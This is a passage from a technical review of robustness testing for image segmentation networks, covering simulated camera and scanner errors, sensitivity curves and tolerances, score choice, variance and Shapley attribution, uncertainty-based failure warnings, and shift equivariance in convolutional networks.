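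### Generic corruptions and models of the sensor

Kamann and Rother made almost 400,000 test images by applying 19 types of corruption to three collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. They then used the images to test networks trained on clean ones. Most of the corruptions came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for classifying whole images. Kamann and Rother thought it lacked realism, so they added noise that is stronger in dark areas, the barrel distortion of a lens, and lens blur that grows towards the edges of the picture. They calculated the blur for three lenses with optical design software.

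Their score was mean IoU, the average IoU over the classes, in percent. On street scenes, their best version of the DeepLabv3+ network scored 78.6 on clean images, 76.4 with lens blur and 60.4 with Gaussian blur. Most of the other networks also lost only about two points to lens blur, although two older ones lost five and seven. The paper does not report matching the strength of the two blurs, so the difference may come from the amount of blur rather than its shape. The results therefore don't show that Gaussian blur is an unfair test or that real lenses are harmless.

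The results for lens distortion are less reassuring. The network GSCNN had the highest scores on clean images (80.9) and with lens blur (80.3), but scored only 42.7 with distortion, where the DeepLabv3+ versions scored between 65.5 and 73.0. Kamann and Rother distorted the reference masks together with the images, so the displacement alone doesn't explain GSCNN's loss. Blur and distortion are both properties of a lens, but a network's response to one is evidently a poor guide to its response to the other. Someone choosing a network for a wide-angle camera wouldn't see this in an average over all 19 corruptions.

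The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is an open-source package for testing models with realistic changes to images. In the tutorial *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, Brandon RichardWebster and Emily Veenhuis of the software company Kitware contrast it with augmentation libraries such as Albumentations. They say NRTK offers "physics-based, sensor-specific perturbations" through a library that models how light travels to a sensor and becomes a digital image. Some of its settings are physical quantities, such as the sensor's pixel spacing, its bit depth or the strength of atmospheric turbulence. An engineer can therefore test whether a model would still work with an 8-bit sensor instead of a 16-bit one before buying it.

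The claim is fair for these functions. Others are closer to the libraries from which the tutorial distinguishes NRTK, and NRTK's lens flare is an Albumentations effect inside a wrapper. The tutorial's main example increases haze on a drone photograph in 30 steps, from a factor of 0 to 2.7, and runs an object detector on each version. The detector's score reached zero at a factor of about 2.5. The tutorial does not convert the factor into visibility in metres or estimate how often a drone would meet such haze, so it provides a curve of S(e) without p(e). Another example simulates up to 275 water drops on the lens, with the same random seed throughout. RichardWebster and Veenhuis note that the placement of the drops matters as well as their number, and advise repeating the test with several seeds.

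### Cases that cross the boundaries

Some work fits none of the four rows of the table. In *Self-Supervised Tree-level Biomass Estimation in Urban Environments*, Bermudez, Zhong and colleagues (2026) mapped trees and buildings over 810 square kilometres of Ontario. Their network received aerial photographs and a height map from LiDAR, an airborne instrument that measures distance with laser pulses. The photographs and height map came from separate surveys and did not line up exactly. The team calculated a combined offset of 0.61 m from the stated accuracies of the two products, 50 cm and 35 cm.

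They then measured the misregistration in each of 5,356 map tiles by trying shifts of up to 8 pixels (4 m) along each axis and keeping the one that best matched edges in the photograph to edges in the height map. The median offset was 1.00 m, well above the figure from the specifications. They flagged 661 tiles as probably misaligned, and the 95th percentile of the offsets among those was 4.30 m. The true offsets may be larger in places, since the search was limited to 8 pixels along each axis.

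These data would be nearly ideal for an error model used in testing, but Bermudez and colleagues used them for training. Each time they gave the network a training example, they shifted the photograph by a random amount of up to 8 pixels along each axis. They left the height map in place, along with the training labels, which came largely from it. Ordinary augmentation would have moved all three together and taught the network nothing about misregistration. The size of the shift came from an instrument, as in simulated measurement error, but the purpose was training, as in augmentation.

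Training and testing also call for different distributions of shifts. If every shift of up to 8 pixels along each axis is equally likely, half of the training shifts are longer than 3.2 m, and only about 5% are 1 m or less. The median measured offset was 1 m. Exaggerating the shifts is reasonable in training because it gives the network many examples of rare, large offsets. A test should draw from the measured offsets instead, because exaggerated shifts would make the network look much less reliable than it is.

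Test-time augmentation is a different kind of exception because it happens whenever someone uses the model, rather than during training or testing. The software segments altered copies of an image, such as flipped ones, reverses the alteration on each mask and averages the masks. This is meant to improve the mask or to estimate uncertainty from how much the copies' masks differ, as in the comparison by Wang and colleagues on images of Berlin.

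Averaging masks over altered copies of an image would look almost exactly like the Monte Carlo method if the software drew its alterations from the instrument's error distribution. But flipped copies can't reveal an error that the recorded image already contains. If the instrument has displaced an object two pixels to the right, the object is two pixels too far left in a mirrored copy, and its mask is two pixels too far right once the software flips it back, so all the copies agree on the wrong position. The averaging is best treated as part of the segmenter. The tester adds one simulated measurement error to the image, lets the software make its copies from the result, and scores the averaged mask.

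### Testing on errors that the model has trained on

Training on simulated errors creates a problem for any later test that uses the same errors. *Pre-Deployment Robustness Stress Testing for CT Segmentation Systems* (Kang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a segmenter for abdominal organs. The paper's own method, RAMP, applies two to four random corruptions, such as noise, blur or stripes, to most training images. On the AbdomenCT-1K dataset, standard training with the nnU-Net package gave a mean Dice of 0.633 on corrupted images, and RAMP raised this to 0.789. On clean images, RAMP lowered the score from 0.923 to 0.859.

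The network was tested on new patients, but all 13 types of corruption in the test had also been used in training. The sizes of the corruptions probably overlap too. The training noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.20, on a scale where the full range of brightness is 1, and the five test levels run from 0.05 to 0.25. If these levels are standard deviations, which the paper does not state, four of the five are within the trained range.

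The choice of corruptions strongly affects how RAMP compares with other training methods. Its largest gain was for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random voxels black or white. RAMP scored 0.760 on this type, against 0.253 for the best of the other methods, and this accounts for a third of its total advantage over the best alternative for each type. Yet a CT scanner calculates every voxel from many X-ray measurements, so it is unlikely to produce isolated black and white dots. RAMP was behind on six of the 13 types, including blur (0.847 against 0.911) and reduced resolution (0.857 against 0.925). A hospital whose scans are mostly a little blurred would therefore be better off with one of the other methods, despite RAMP's higher average.

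Kang and colleagues anticipated the objection about overlap. They repeated the training eight times, leaving out one type of corruption each time, and report Dice scores between 0.871 and 0.896 on AbdomenCT-1K for the type left out. These scores are hard to accept, because leaving a corruption out of training should not make a network so much better at handling it. For salt-and-pepper noise, the network trained without it scored 0.895, while the one trained with it scored 0.760. For a mixture of noise, blur and uneven brightness, the figures are 0.888 and 0.642. The higher scores look like those the paper gives for clean images, so they may not come from corrupted images. The design also has a weakness, because a network trained without Gaussian noise is still trained on three other kinds of noise, plus a mixture that contains Gaussian noise.

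Testing a network on the same kind of simulated error it was trained on can show whether the training worked, but it can't expose a mistake in the error model, because the network has learned from the same mistake. For example, a network trained on the rocket-fuel study's simulated tilts might learn to ignore duplicated strips, which no camera produces. It would then pass the test without handling a real tilt any better. Something similar may have happened to the motion detector of Manso Jimeno and colleagues, which achieved 98% precision and recall on simulated motion but at first missed much of the real motion in new scans.

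Developers should train on the errors they expect, provided they keep other errors back for testing. If photographs and height maps are often a metre out of line, leaving misaligned pairs out of training just to keep the test pure would produce a worse network. How informative the test is depends on how much the held-back errors differ from those used in training.

The least demanding option is to simulate the error with the same rule as in training, but at sizes outside the trained range. Borges, Shaw and colleagues (2021) did this with scanner settings in *The role of MRI physics in brain segmentation CNNs*. They simulated many images of the same brain, using equations that relate a scanner's settings to the brightness of each tissue. They then trained a network on these images, with the settings as an additional input. For one type of scan, the inversion time, a delay that affects contrast,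 ranged from 600 to 1,200 milliseconds in training and from 100 to 2,000 in the test. The Dice score for grey matter was 0.971 both inside and outside the trained range. But the relative variation in grey matter volume, which should be the same in every image of one brain, rose from 0.04% inside the range to 0.47% outside it. For a standard network without these additions, the variation rose from 0.64% to 2.25%. The training therefore helped well beyond its own range, though by less than the Dice scores suggest. All the test images came from the same equations as the training images, so the test could not show whether the equations are right.

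*Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Clements and colleagues, 2024) bases a network's training on its weaknesses. At four points during training, the method measures how quickly the score falls as each of 24 simple changes becomes stronger, including changes of colour, shifts, rotations, noise and blur. It then picks more training strengths from the ranges where the score falls fastest. The size of the changes therefore depends on how much harm they do, rather than on an instrument or a fixed series. This brings the method close to an attack, although it still samples from the strengths it has picked and favours the easier ones.

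They compared the result with the best publicly available training recipe for the same network on street scenes. On the 24 changes used in training, mean IoU was 58.4, compared with 52.1 for the public recipe. On ImageNet-C, which shares Gaussian noise and blur with the training set but also contains unfamiliar corruptions, it was 32.6 compared with 31.5. On real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night, it was 26.3 compared with 25.8, while AutoAugment, a standard augmentation method, reached 26.9. The gain over the public recipe was 6.3 points on familiar changes but half a point in real bad weather, so anyone testing only on familiar changes would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

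Even when the remedy works, whether it is worthwhile depends on how common the errors are. RAMP costs 0.064 of Dice on a clean scan and gains 0.156 on a corrupted one. If a share q of a hospital's scans were as bad as the corrupted test images, RAMP would have the higher average only if

0.156 q > 0.064 (1 − q)

which means that q has to exceed 29%. A hospital that cares more about avoiding total failures might accept RAMP at a lower share, since its average Dice under the worst corruption for each scan was 0.38, against zero for standard training. The benchmark gives no value for q. It has to come from the hospital's own scanners.

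## Measuring sensitivity

A segmenter's sensitivity is how much its output changes for a given size of input error. A tester can measure it by plotting a sensitivity curve, which shows a score for the mask against the size of the error. People usually condense the curve into one or two numbers, which can be badly misleading when the score drops abruptly or when a few images do much worse than the rest.

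### The curve, its slope and the tolerance

To draw the curve, the tester adds an error of one size to every test image, runs the segmenter and averages the scores, then repeats this with larger errors. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) includes such curves for brain scans. The researchers altered the scans in 11 ways, each at five severities, and tested how well a U-Net outlined the hippocampus, the fluid-filled ventricles and small lesions in the white matter.

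The horizontal axis is most useful in physical units, such as millimetres or degrees, because the tester can then compare its values with the instrument's uncertainty. Severity levels from 1 to 5 don't allow this comparison. Boone and colleagues set their levels by looking at many altered scans, because they knew of few measurements of how much scans vary between hospitals.

If S(e) is again the score after an error of size e, now averaged over the test images, the slope of the curve near zero is

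[S(0) − S(h)] / h

for some small error h. It gives the loss of score per pixel, millimetre or degree. If h is too small, no pixel's score crosses the threshold and the slope comes out as zero. The instrument's standard uncertainty is a sensible value for h.

The tolerance is the largest error up to which the output stays acceptable. A tester can compare it with the instrument's errors. For example, if a crop-mapping segmenter tolerates shifts of up to one pixel, the Sentinel-2 statistics given earlier mean that 7% of Sentinel-2A products and 12% of Sentinel-2B products have shifts beyond its tolerance.

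A model can score highest at a nonzero level of error. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, trained a network to segment road scenes and added simulated windshield blur to its training images. The network's mean IoU was highest for images with about the average blur of the training set, and lower for perfectly sharp ones. Near zero error, the score therefore rises with error, where a tester would expect it to fall. They fitted a formula to the curve, with a straight line for the gentle rise and an exponential for the steep fall, and proposed using its coefficients to set the conditions in which a car's camera may operate. When the curve has a peak, those conditions include a minimum blur as well as a maximum, because the score also drops when images are too sharp.

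The same experiment shows that the choice of horizontal axis matters. Suppliers of car cameras often specify sharpness as the contrast that remains at one level of detail. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.54 with mean IoU, compared with 0.75 for the Strehl ratio, which combines all levels of detail. With strong blur, images that were equally sharp by the suppliers' measure had widely different scores, so a tolerance read from that curve would be unreliable.

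### Which mask to score against

As the displaced square showed, the Dice score after a shift depends on whether the true mask stays in place or moves with the image. A tester can also use a third reference, the segmenter's own prediction for the unaltered image. For a disc, a formula gives the effect of any shift. If a segmenter perfectly outlines a disc of radius r both before and after the image shifts by d pixels, its Dice score against the unmoved true mask is the area that the two discs share, divided by the area of one disc:

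Dice = (2/π) [arccos(q) − q √(1 − q²)], where q = d / 2r

A shift of 2 pixels gives a q of 0.05 and a Dice of 0.94 when the radius is 20, and a q of 0.2 and a Dice of 0.75 when the radius is 5.

| Reference mask | What the score measures | Dice, radius 20 | Dice, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mask, left in place | Whether the outline is in the right place | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| True mask, moved with the image | Whether the segmenter added an error of its own | 1 | 1 |
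| The segmenter's prediction for the unaltered image | How much the output changed | 0.94 | 0.75 |

For small shifts the formula is close to 1 − 2d/(πr), so the slope is 2/(πr) per pixel, or 0.032 for the large disc and 0.127 for the small one. If the user requires a Dice score of at least 0.9, the tolerance is about 3.1 pixels for the large disc and 0.8 for the small one. The segmenter causes none of this difference. HD95 is about 2 pixels for both discs.

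Boone and colleagues moved the true masks along with the images whenever an alteration changed the position or shape of the anatomy. Their curves therefore measure only the network's mistakes and leave out the displacement. When an error changes only the brightness of an image, the true mask does not move, so the first two references are the same.

The third reference needs no hand-drawn masks, so a hospital can use it on as many of its own scans as it likes. Its weakness is that it measures stability rather than accuracy. A segmenter that always returns the same wrong mask gets a perfect score. The comparison still limits how much the accuracy can have changed, because 1 − IoU behaves like a distance and obeys the triangle inequality. If the true mask stays in place,

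|IoU after − IoU before| ≤ 1 − IoU(mask before, mask after)

where the two scores on the left are against the true mask. If the masks before and after the error overlap with an IoU of 0.95, the segmenter's accuracy can't have changed by more than 0.05, even if nobody knows what that accuracy is. A low overlap is harder to interpret, since the mask may have changed from one wrong answer to another, or even improved.

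### The choice of score

Different scores can also rank the same errors differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kujur (2026) tested a network that outlines the nucleus and cytoplasm of white blood cells, using seven kinds of alteration on 80 microscope images. At the highest severity, a simulated change in stain colour lowered Dice only from 0.959 to 0.942. But Boundary Dice, which compares only the outlines of the masks, fell from 0.342 to 0.256, and HD95 nearly doubled, from 3.1 to 5.9 pixels. Increased contrast was clearly the most harmful alteration by Dice, with a score of 0.882, but the stain change was slightly worse by Boundary Dice. Someone measuring the shape of a nucleus should therefore look at the outline scores, even though Dice barely changes with stain.

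HD95 is infinite when a mask is empty, so Boone and colleagues left empty masks out of the average and plotted their percentage on the same graph. Readers need that percentage because the average could improve as the error grows if the worst cases drop out of it.

### How slopes and averages mislead

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, generated brain scans of 60 simulated patients, 49 of them with a tumour. They trained a U-Net, and a variant called Attention U-Net that suppresses irrelevant parts of the image, on slices from 42 patients. They used 8 patients to choose the best version of each network and tested on 400 slices from the remaining 10, with eight corruptions at five severities. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation ranged from 0.15 to 1.40 times that of the brightness within the head. The U-Net's Dice scores for the whole tumour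 were:

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.951 | 0.323 | 0.110 | 0.062 |

The score barely changes between the clean images and severity 1. Extending a straight line through severities 1 and 2 gives a score of 0.914 at severity 3, but the actual score is 0.323. The average score over the five severities is 0.487, which isn't close to the score at any of them.

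The tolerance describes this curve better. According to the paper, an automatic outline of a brain tumour generally needs a Dice score above about 0.75 to 0.86 to be useful in planning radiotherapy. The U-Net's score drops from above this range to below it between severities 2 and 3, so the tolerance lies between those severities whichever limit a hospital chooses. A tester could locate it more precisely by trying the noise level halfway between the two, then repeating this in the half where the score crosses the limit. Four such steps narrow the interval to a sixteenth of its width.

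Simulated heads are simpler than real ones, so the network may fail at a different noise level in practice. But the abrupt fall also occurs with real scans. When Boone and colleagues doubled the noise in real scans from 0.16 to 0.32 times the variation in the image, the average Dice fell by at least half and HD95 increased tenfold in all three tasks.

Weighting the severities makes an average more meaningful, but the result then depends heavily on the weights. Boone and colleagues gave each severity two thirds of the weight of the one below it, because extreme errors are rarer. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, measured the noise in a collection of lung scans and based the weights on how common each level was. Their weights were 0.221, 0.044 and 0.006 for the three lowest levels and zero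 for the rest. Applying each scheme to the U-Net's noise curve above, purely as an illustration, gives an average loss of Dice of

- 0.50 with equal weights
- 0.29 with the weights of Boone and colleagues
- 0.02 with the weights from the lung scans.

The network and the curve are the same in all three cases. Measured weights are the right approach because they bring the average close to the expected loss for a particular instrument. Highton and colleagues used unevenly spaced noise levels (10, 20, 50, 100 units and so on), so each frequency should also be multiplied by the width of the range that its level represents. Otherwise the higher levels get too little weight.

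An average loss can also make the better network look worse. Highton and colleagues trained a 3D U-Net to outline the liver, with and without first limiting the images to brightness values near the liver's. This step raised the Dice score on clean scans from 0.808 to 0.908, but it also raised the average loss under noise from 0.123 to 0.217, so they concluded that it made the network less robust. Subtracting each loss from the clean score, however, gives 0.685 without the step and 0.691 with it, so the two networks do about equally well under noise. The second loses more only because its clean score is higher. A hospital choosing between them should compare their scores under noise.

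### When most patients are fine

Averages over patients raise a similar problem. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model* (Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that outlines head and neck tumours and the lymph nodes they have spread to. Its input was a CT scan and a PET scan, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar. The team trained the network on 474 patients and tested it on another 50. They made 36 altered versions per patient by applying six perturbations, at three severities, to the CT and PET scans separately.

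Blur, ghosting and rigid motion changed the median Dice by less than 0.05. Spike noise (regular stripes across the image) and bias field (a gradual drift in brightness) did much more harm, sometimes erasing a lymph node's mask entirely or breaking it into scattered fragments.

A median can hide such failures. If a perturbation erased the node in 20 of 50 patients and left the other 30 masks unchanged, the median change in Dice would be zero. Motion appears to be a real example. It hardly changed the median, yet the team included it among the three most damaging perturbations when choosing altered scans for doctors to grade. Severe motion in the PET scan also created false bright spots that resembled diseased nodes.

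Two experienced radiation oncologists graded the outlines on a five-point scale, and the team counted a grade of 3 or more as usable. On unaltered scans, 79.7% of primary tumour outlines and 73.4% of node outlines were usable. On altered scans, the figures were 77.8% and 27.9%. The large drop for nodes is not an estimate of what would happen in a clinic, because the altered group had only 18 cases, each with one of the three worst perturbations. The doctors also compared these with 32 other cases rather than with clean scans of the same patients.

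The paper doesn't establish how often a perturbation made the model miss a node. In its discussion of failures, the paper reports five missed nodes and four missed primary tumours, but it gives the same numbers for unaltered scans. A more useful result would be the share of patients whose mask falls below the acceptable limit at each severity. With 50 patients that share would be uncertain, but it would reveal failures that don't show up in the median.

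Dice scores fell more under spike noise for large tumours and nodes than for small ones, the reverse of the disc example. Schanne and colleagues suggest that a large lesion gives noise more room to break up the mask. Part of the reason may simply be that small lesions often start with low scores, and a lesion that scores 0.2 on a clean scan can't lose more than 0.2.

Simulated error sometimes improves a mask. When Highton and colleagues added noise to lung scans, the average Dice fell, but some patients' scores rose because the noise hid features that the network had mistaken for nodules. They also simulated a patient tilting during the scan, which leaves a visible break between two slices. When the break was right next to a nodule, scores improved in some cases because the break coincided with the nodule's true edge and revealed the nodule's position. They therefore recommend positioning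 such artefacts at random rather than relative to the true mask. Their test set had only 30 patients for each organ, so a few such improvements could noticeably change the average.

### Dividing the effect among several errors

A real image usually contains several errors at once, and someone who wants to improve the instrument needs to know which of them matters most. If the Monte Carlo method has already produced a distribution of outputs, its variance can be divided among the errors. For independent errors, the share due to error Xᵢ alone is

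Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the number that describes the mask. To calculate the numerator, one fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages Y over all the other errors, and finds how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. This share is called a first-order Sobol index. *Second-order* indices measure the additional effect of two errors acting together, and *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the total index as an error's whole contribution, both direct and through other errors.

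Suppose the edge of a mask is misplaced by the sum of two independent errors, an aiming error with a standard deviation of 2 mm and a calibration error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Their variances are 4 mm² and 1 mm², so they account for 80% and 20% of the total variance. Halving the aiming error lowers the total standard deviation from 2.2 mm to 1.4 mm, while halving the calibration error lowers it only to 2.1 mm.

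The effects of different errors on a segmenter rarely just add up. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, tested a network that BMW uses to check the emblems on its cars. The network classifies whole images, but the method would work equally well for a segmentation mask. They took 100 photographs with a real camera at different combinations of rotation and brightness, then fitted a smooth polynomial to the network's output so that they could calculate the indices with little computation. Brightness alone accounted for 23% of the variance, rotation alone for 37%, and their interaction for 40%. Changing one error at a time would have missed the interaction.

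These percentages depend on the range over which each error is varied. Bahr and colleagues rotated the emblem through a full circle and varied the light from darkness to 7,000 lux. If the emblems in a factory never tilt by more than a few degrees, rotation might account for hardly any of the variance there. The percentages also describe changes in the network's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to a class. Because this output wasn't compared with the correct answer, they don't show which errors cause the network's mistakes.

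The effect of an error can also depend on the scene. *ADEPT* (2026) tested a network that estimates distance from a single photograph, using 16 camera configurations and four types of scene. The configuration accounted for 70% of the variance in one measure of error, the type of scene for less than 1%, and the interaction between them for 19%. A configuration that works well in one type of scene may therefore do badly in another, and testing with only one type could miss this.

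Variance shares miss any error that lowers every score by the same amount, because such an error adds nothing to the variance. A constant offset in a scanner could ruin every mask and still have a share of zero. An alternative is to divide the average loss among the errors using Shapley values, a method from game theory. An error's Shapley value is the loss it adds, averaged over every order in which the errors could be introduced. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023) uses Shapley values to compare the effects of different optical faults in a windshield.

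Suppose blur alone lowers the Dice score by 0.02, noise alone lowers it by 0.04, and both together lower it by 0.10. Blur adds 0.02 to the loss if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes after noise, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.04. Noise adds 0.04 or 0.08, so its value is 0.06. The two values add up to the full loss of 0.10, with the interaction split equally between them. Wolf and his co-authors wanted such results to help turn a requirement on the network's score into one that a windshield manufacturer can measure.

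### Whether the model's own uncertainty reveals the damage

In everyday use, a new scan has no true mask, so nobody can calculate its Dice score. The segmenter's uncertainty might serve as a warning instead. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal tested this with much the same method as the rocket-fuel study. They ran Attention U-Net 30 times on each slice, calculated the entropy from those runs, and averaged it over the slice. They counted a slice as failed if its Dice score was below 0.65.

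They measured the quality of the warning by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed slice has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect warning scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. At severity 3, the results for 120 slices with tumours were:

| Corruption | Mean Dice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
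| Occlusion (missing patches) | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

Uncertainty was a good warning of failure for contrast and noise. For the other four corruptions it was worse than chance, because failed slices tended to have lower uncertainty than successful ones. If a hospital sent its most uncertain slices of blurred scans to a doctor for review, it would mostly send those with good masks and miss those with bad ones.

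The paper attributes the poor results for milder corruptions to the small number of failures. That does make the figures unreliable, but there may also be a systematic cause. Uncertainty was highest along the edge of a tumour, so a large tumour raises the slice's average even when the network outlines it well. If blur hides a small tumour completely, the slice may look like ordinary brain tissue, and the network's uncertainty may be low throughout.

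Averaging 30 runs also seemed to recover much of the accuracy lost to noise. The mean Dice was 0.911, compared with 0.486 for a single run at the same severity. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal attribute the improvement to averaging, but the two figures come from different sets of slices. The single runs covered all 400 test slices, including many without a tumour, where a few wrongly marked pixels can reduce Dice to almost zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving those slices out.

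Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three copies of nnU-Net on real brain tumour scans, each from a different random starting point. They measured disagreement at each voxel as the variance of the three predicted probabilities. They then altered the scans of 271 patients not used in training, with noise, bias field, blur and contrast changes, and left the true masks unchanged.

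A severe bias field lowered a single network's Dice from 0.900 to 0.882, increasing the shortfall from a perfect score by 18%. The network's own uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between the three networks responded more strongly, rising by 23%, and by 31% under severe blur. These percentages exaggerate the difference because disagreement is measured as variance, which is a squared quantity. In terms of standard deviation, the increases are roughly 11% and 14%.

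Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these figures. For each corruption and severity, Shet and colleagues drew one random pattern and applied it to all 271 patients. Each bias-field result therefore averages over many patients but only one field, and another field might have had a different effect. The corruptions were also mild and changed most masks very little, so the study doesn't test whether disagreement can be used to detect severe segmentation failures.

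A rise in average disagreement also doesn't show that an alarm would work on individual scans. If disagreement normally varies by a factor of two between patients, a rise of 31% will not stand out. To test an alarm, a tester can record the uncertainty of every mask while drawing the sensitivity curve, set the alarm threshold at a level that few clean scans reach, and count how many unacceptable masks exceed it.

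## Errors of position

A position error can reach a segmenter in three ways. The whole image can shift, as when a machined part stops slightly past its intended position under an inspection camera. One image can be misaligned with another of the same place, such as this year's aerial photograph with last year's. The recorded pose of the camera (its position and direction) can also be wrong even though the pixels are correct, so that software puts a good mask in the wrong place. To simulate these errors, a tester shifts the entire input, shifts only one of the images, or leaves the image alone and alters the pose.

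### Why one pixel matters

Convolution applies the same small filter everywhere, so moving the image simply moves the filter's output. Networks lose this shift equivariance mainly when they shrink the image. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, demonstrates the problem with a row of eight pixels:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

A network that keeps the largest value in each pair reduces this row to 0 1 0 1. Now move the row one pixel to the left, and let the pixel that drops off the end re-enter at the other side:

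0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0

The largest values are now 1 1 1 1, and the stripes have disappeared.

The operation can be split into two steps, and the damage occurs in the second. The first step takes the larger of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, at every position, which turns the original row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. If the input moves by a pixel, this row also moves by a pixel and is otherwise unchanged. The second step keeps only every second value. For the original image, it keeps the values in places 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are 0 1 0 1. After the one-pixel shift, it keeps the values that used to be in places 2, 4, 6 and 8, which are all 1. After a two-pixel shift, it would keep the original four values again, moved along by one place.

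A network that halves the image once is equivariant only for shifts that are multiples of 2 pixels, and each further halving doubles the required multiple. A U-Net that halves the image four times is exactly equivariant only for shifts that are multiples of 16 pixels, and only away from the borders. A test that used only shifts of 16 and 32 pixels would miss the errors at other shifts.

Engineers call this aliasing: detail too fine for a grid of samples vanishes or turns up as a false, coarser pattern. It also explains why half-pixel shifts are harder to handle than whole ones. A whole-pixel shift moves the recorded numbers to new places but leaves the numbers themselves intact. A camera displaced by half a pixel records different numbers. Take a smooth wave with four samples per cycle:

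| Position of the wave | Samples | After negative values become zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Moved by one pixel | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Moved by half a pixel | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 1.41 |

The third column shows the effect of a ReLU, which most networks apply after every filter. A ReLU treats each pixel separately, so a whole-pixel shift only moves its output. But a half-pixel shift changes the total output by 41%, even before any downsampling. This happens because the ReLU creates a sharp corner in the wave, which contains detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent.

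Real offsets are rarely whole numbers of pixels, and about half of the Sentinel-2 offsets given earlier are smaller than half a pixel. The usual way to shift an image by half a pixel is to average neighbouring pixels, which also blurs the image and suppresses noise. A drop in the score could then come from the shift or the smoothing. If a higher-resolution original exists, the tester can shift that by whole pixels and then reduce it to the segmenter's input resolution.

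### Steel strips under a sliding window

When a factory camera photographs parts of the same kind, mechanical play can shift their position in the image by a few pixels from one picture to the next. Qu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation*, imitated this by sliding a cropping window across photographs of silicon steel strip, one pixel at a time. In their opening example, the true defect covers 44 pixels. The network's mask covered 49 pixels at one window position, 55 with the window one pixel higher, and 63 with it one pixel lower. If a factory scrapped every strip with a defect of more than 60 pixels, a one-pixel shift could determine whether it scrapped this strip.

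The team did not measure how far parts move on a real production line, so these figures show how sensitive the network is, not how often a factory would notice it. The simulation does move the image as a real camera would, though, with a new row of pixels entering at one edge and an old one leaving at the other when the window slides.

All the networks in the study trained on randomly placed crops, so the standard U-Net had seen defects in many positions. Its masks still varied, so random shifts in training evidently don't guarantee equivariance.

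### Three remedies

Zhang's remedy is to apply a low-pass filter, which blurs the values slightly, after taking the largest values and before discarding half of them. In the example, replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours (weights ¼, ½, ¼) turns 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 into 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original row and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. The filter reduces the largest difference between the two results from 1 to 0.25.

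An image classification network assigns one label to a whole picture, and researchers measure its consistency as the share of images that get the same label at two different shifts. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang raised the consistency of the ResNet50 network by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

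Blurring can't remove the problem completely, because later layers can magnify the small differences that remain. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.8 and applies a ReLU. The original row becomes 0 0.2 0 0.2 and the shifted row becomes 0 0 0 0, so a pattern again appears in only one of them. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that even an ideal filter leaves such differences.

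They proposed adaptive sampling grids instead. Their network compares the two sets of values it could keep, here 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1, and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. A one-pixel shift swaps the two sets without changing their contents, so the network still keeps 1 1 1 1. An image has four such sets, and the network selects one in the same way.

A classifier can stop after shrinking the image, but a segmenter must also enlarge the result and put every value back where it came from. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, trained a small network to choose which grid of values to keep when shrinking, and made the enlarging layers use the position it had chosen. They measured consistency as the share of pixels that kept their class when they shifted the image, segmented it and shifted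 the mask back. A standard DeepLabv3+ network scored 95.42%. Using the learned choice only in the shrinking layers, which is enough to make a classifier fully consistent, raised this only to 96.23%, while adding the matching enlarging layers raised it to 100%.

A consistency of 95% may not be good enough, because most pixels in a photograph are far from any edge. If the 4.6% of pixels that are unstable all belong to an object that fills a fifth of the image, they make up almost a quarter of the object.

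Adaptive grids rely on a shift only rearranging the recorded numbers, but a half-pixel shift changes the numbers themselves. Alias-free layers handle such shifts by computing the values on a finer grid, applying the ReLU or a similar operation there, then filtering the result and returning it to the original grid. On a grid twice as fine, the wave in the table above has the samples 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1 and −0.71. A half-pixel shift is a whole step on this grid, so it leaves the total unchanged. A quarter-pixel shift still changes the total, but only by about 8%.

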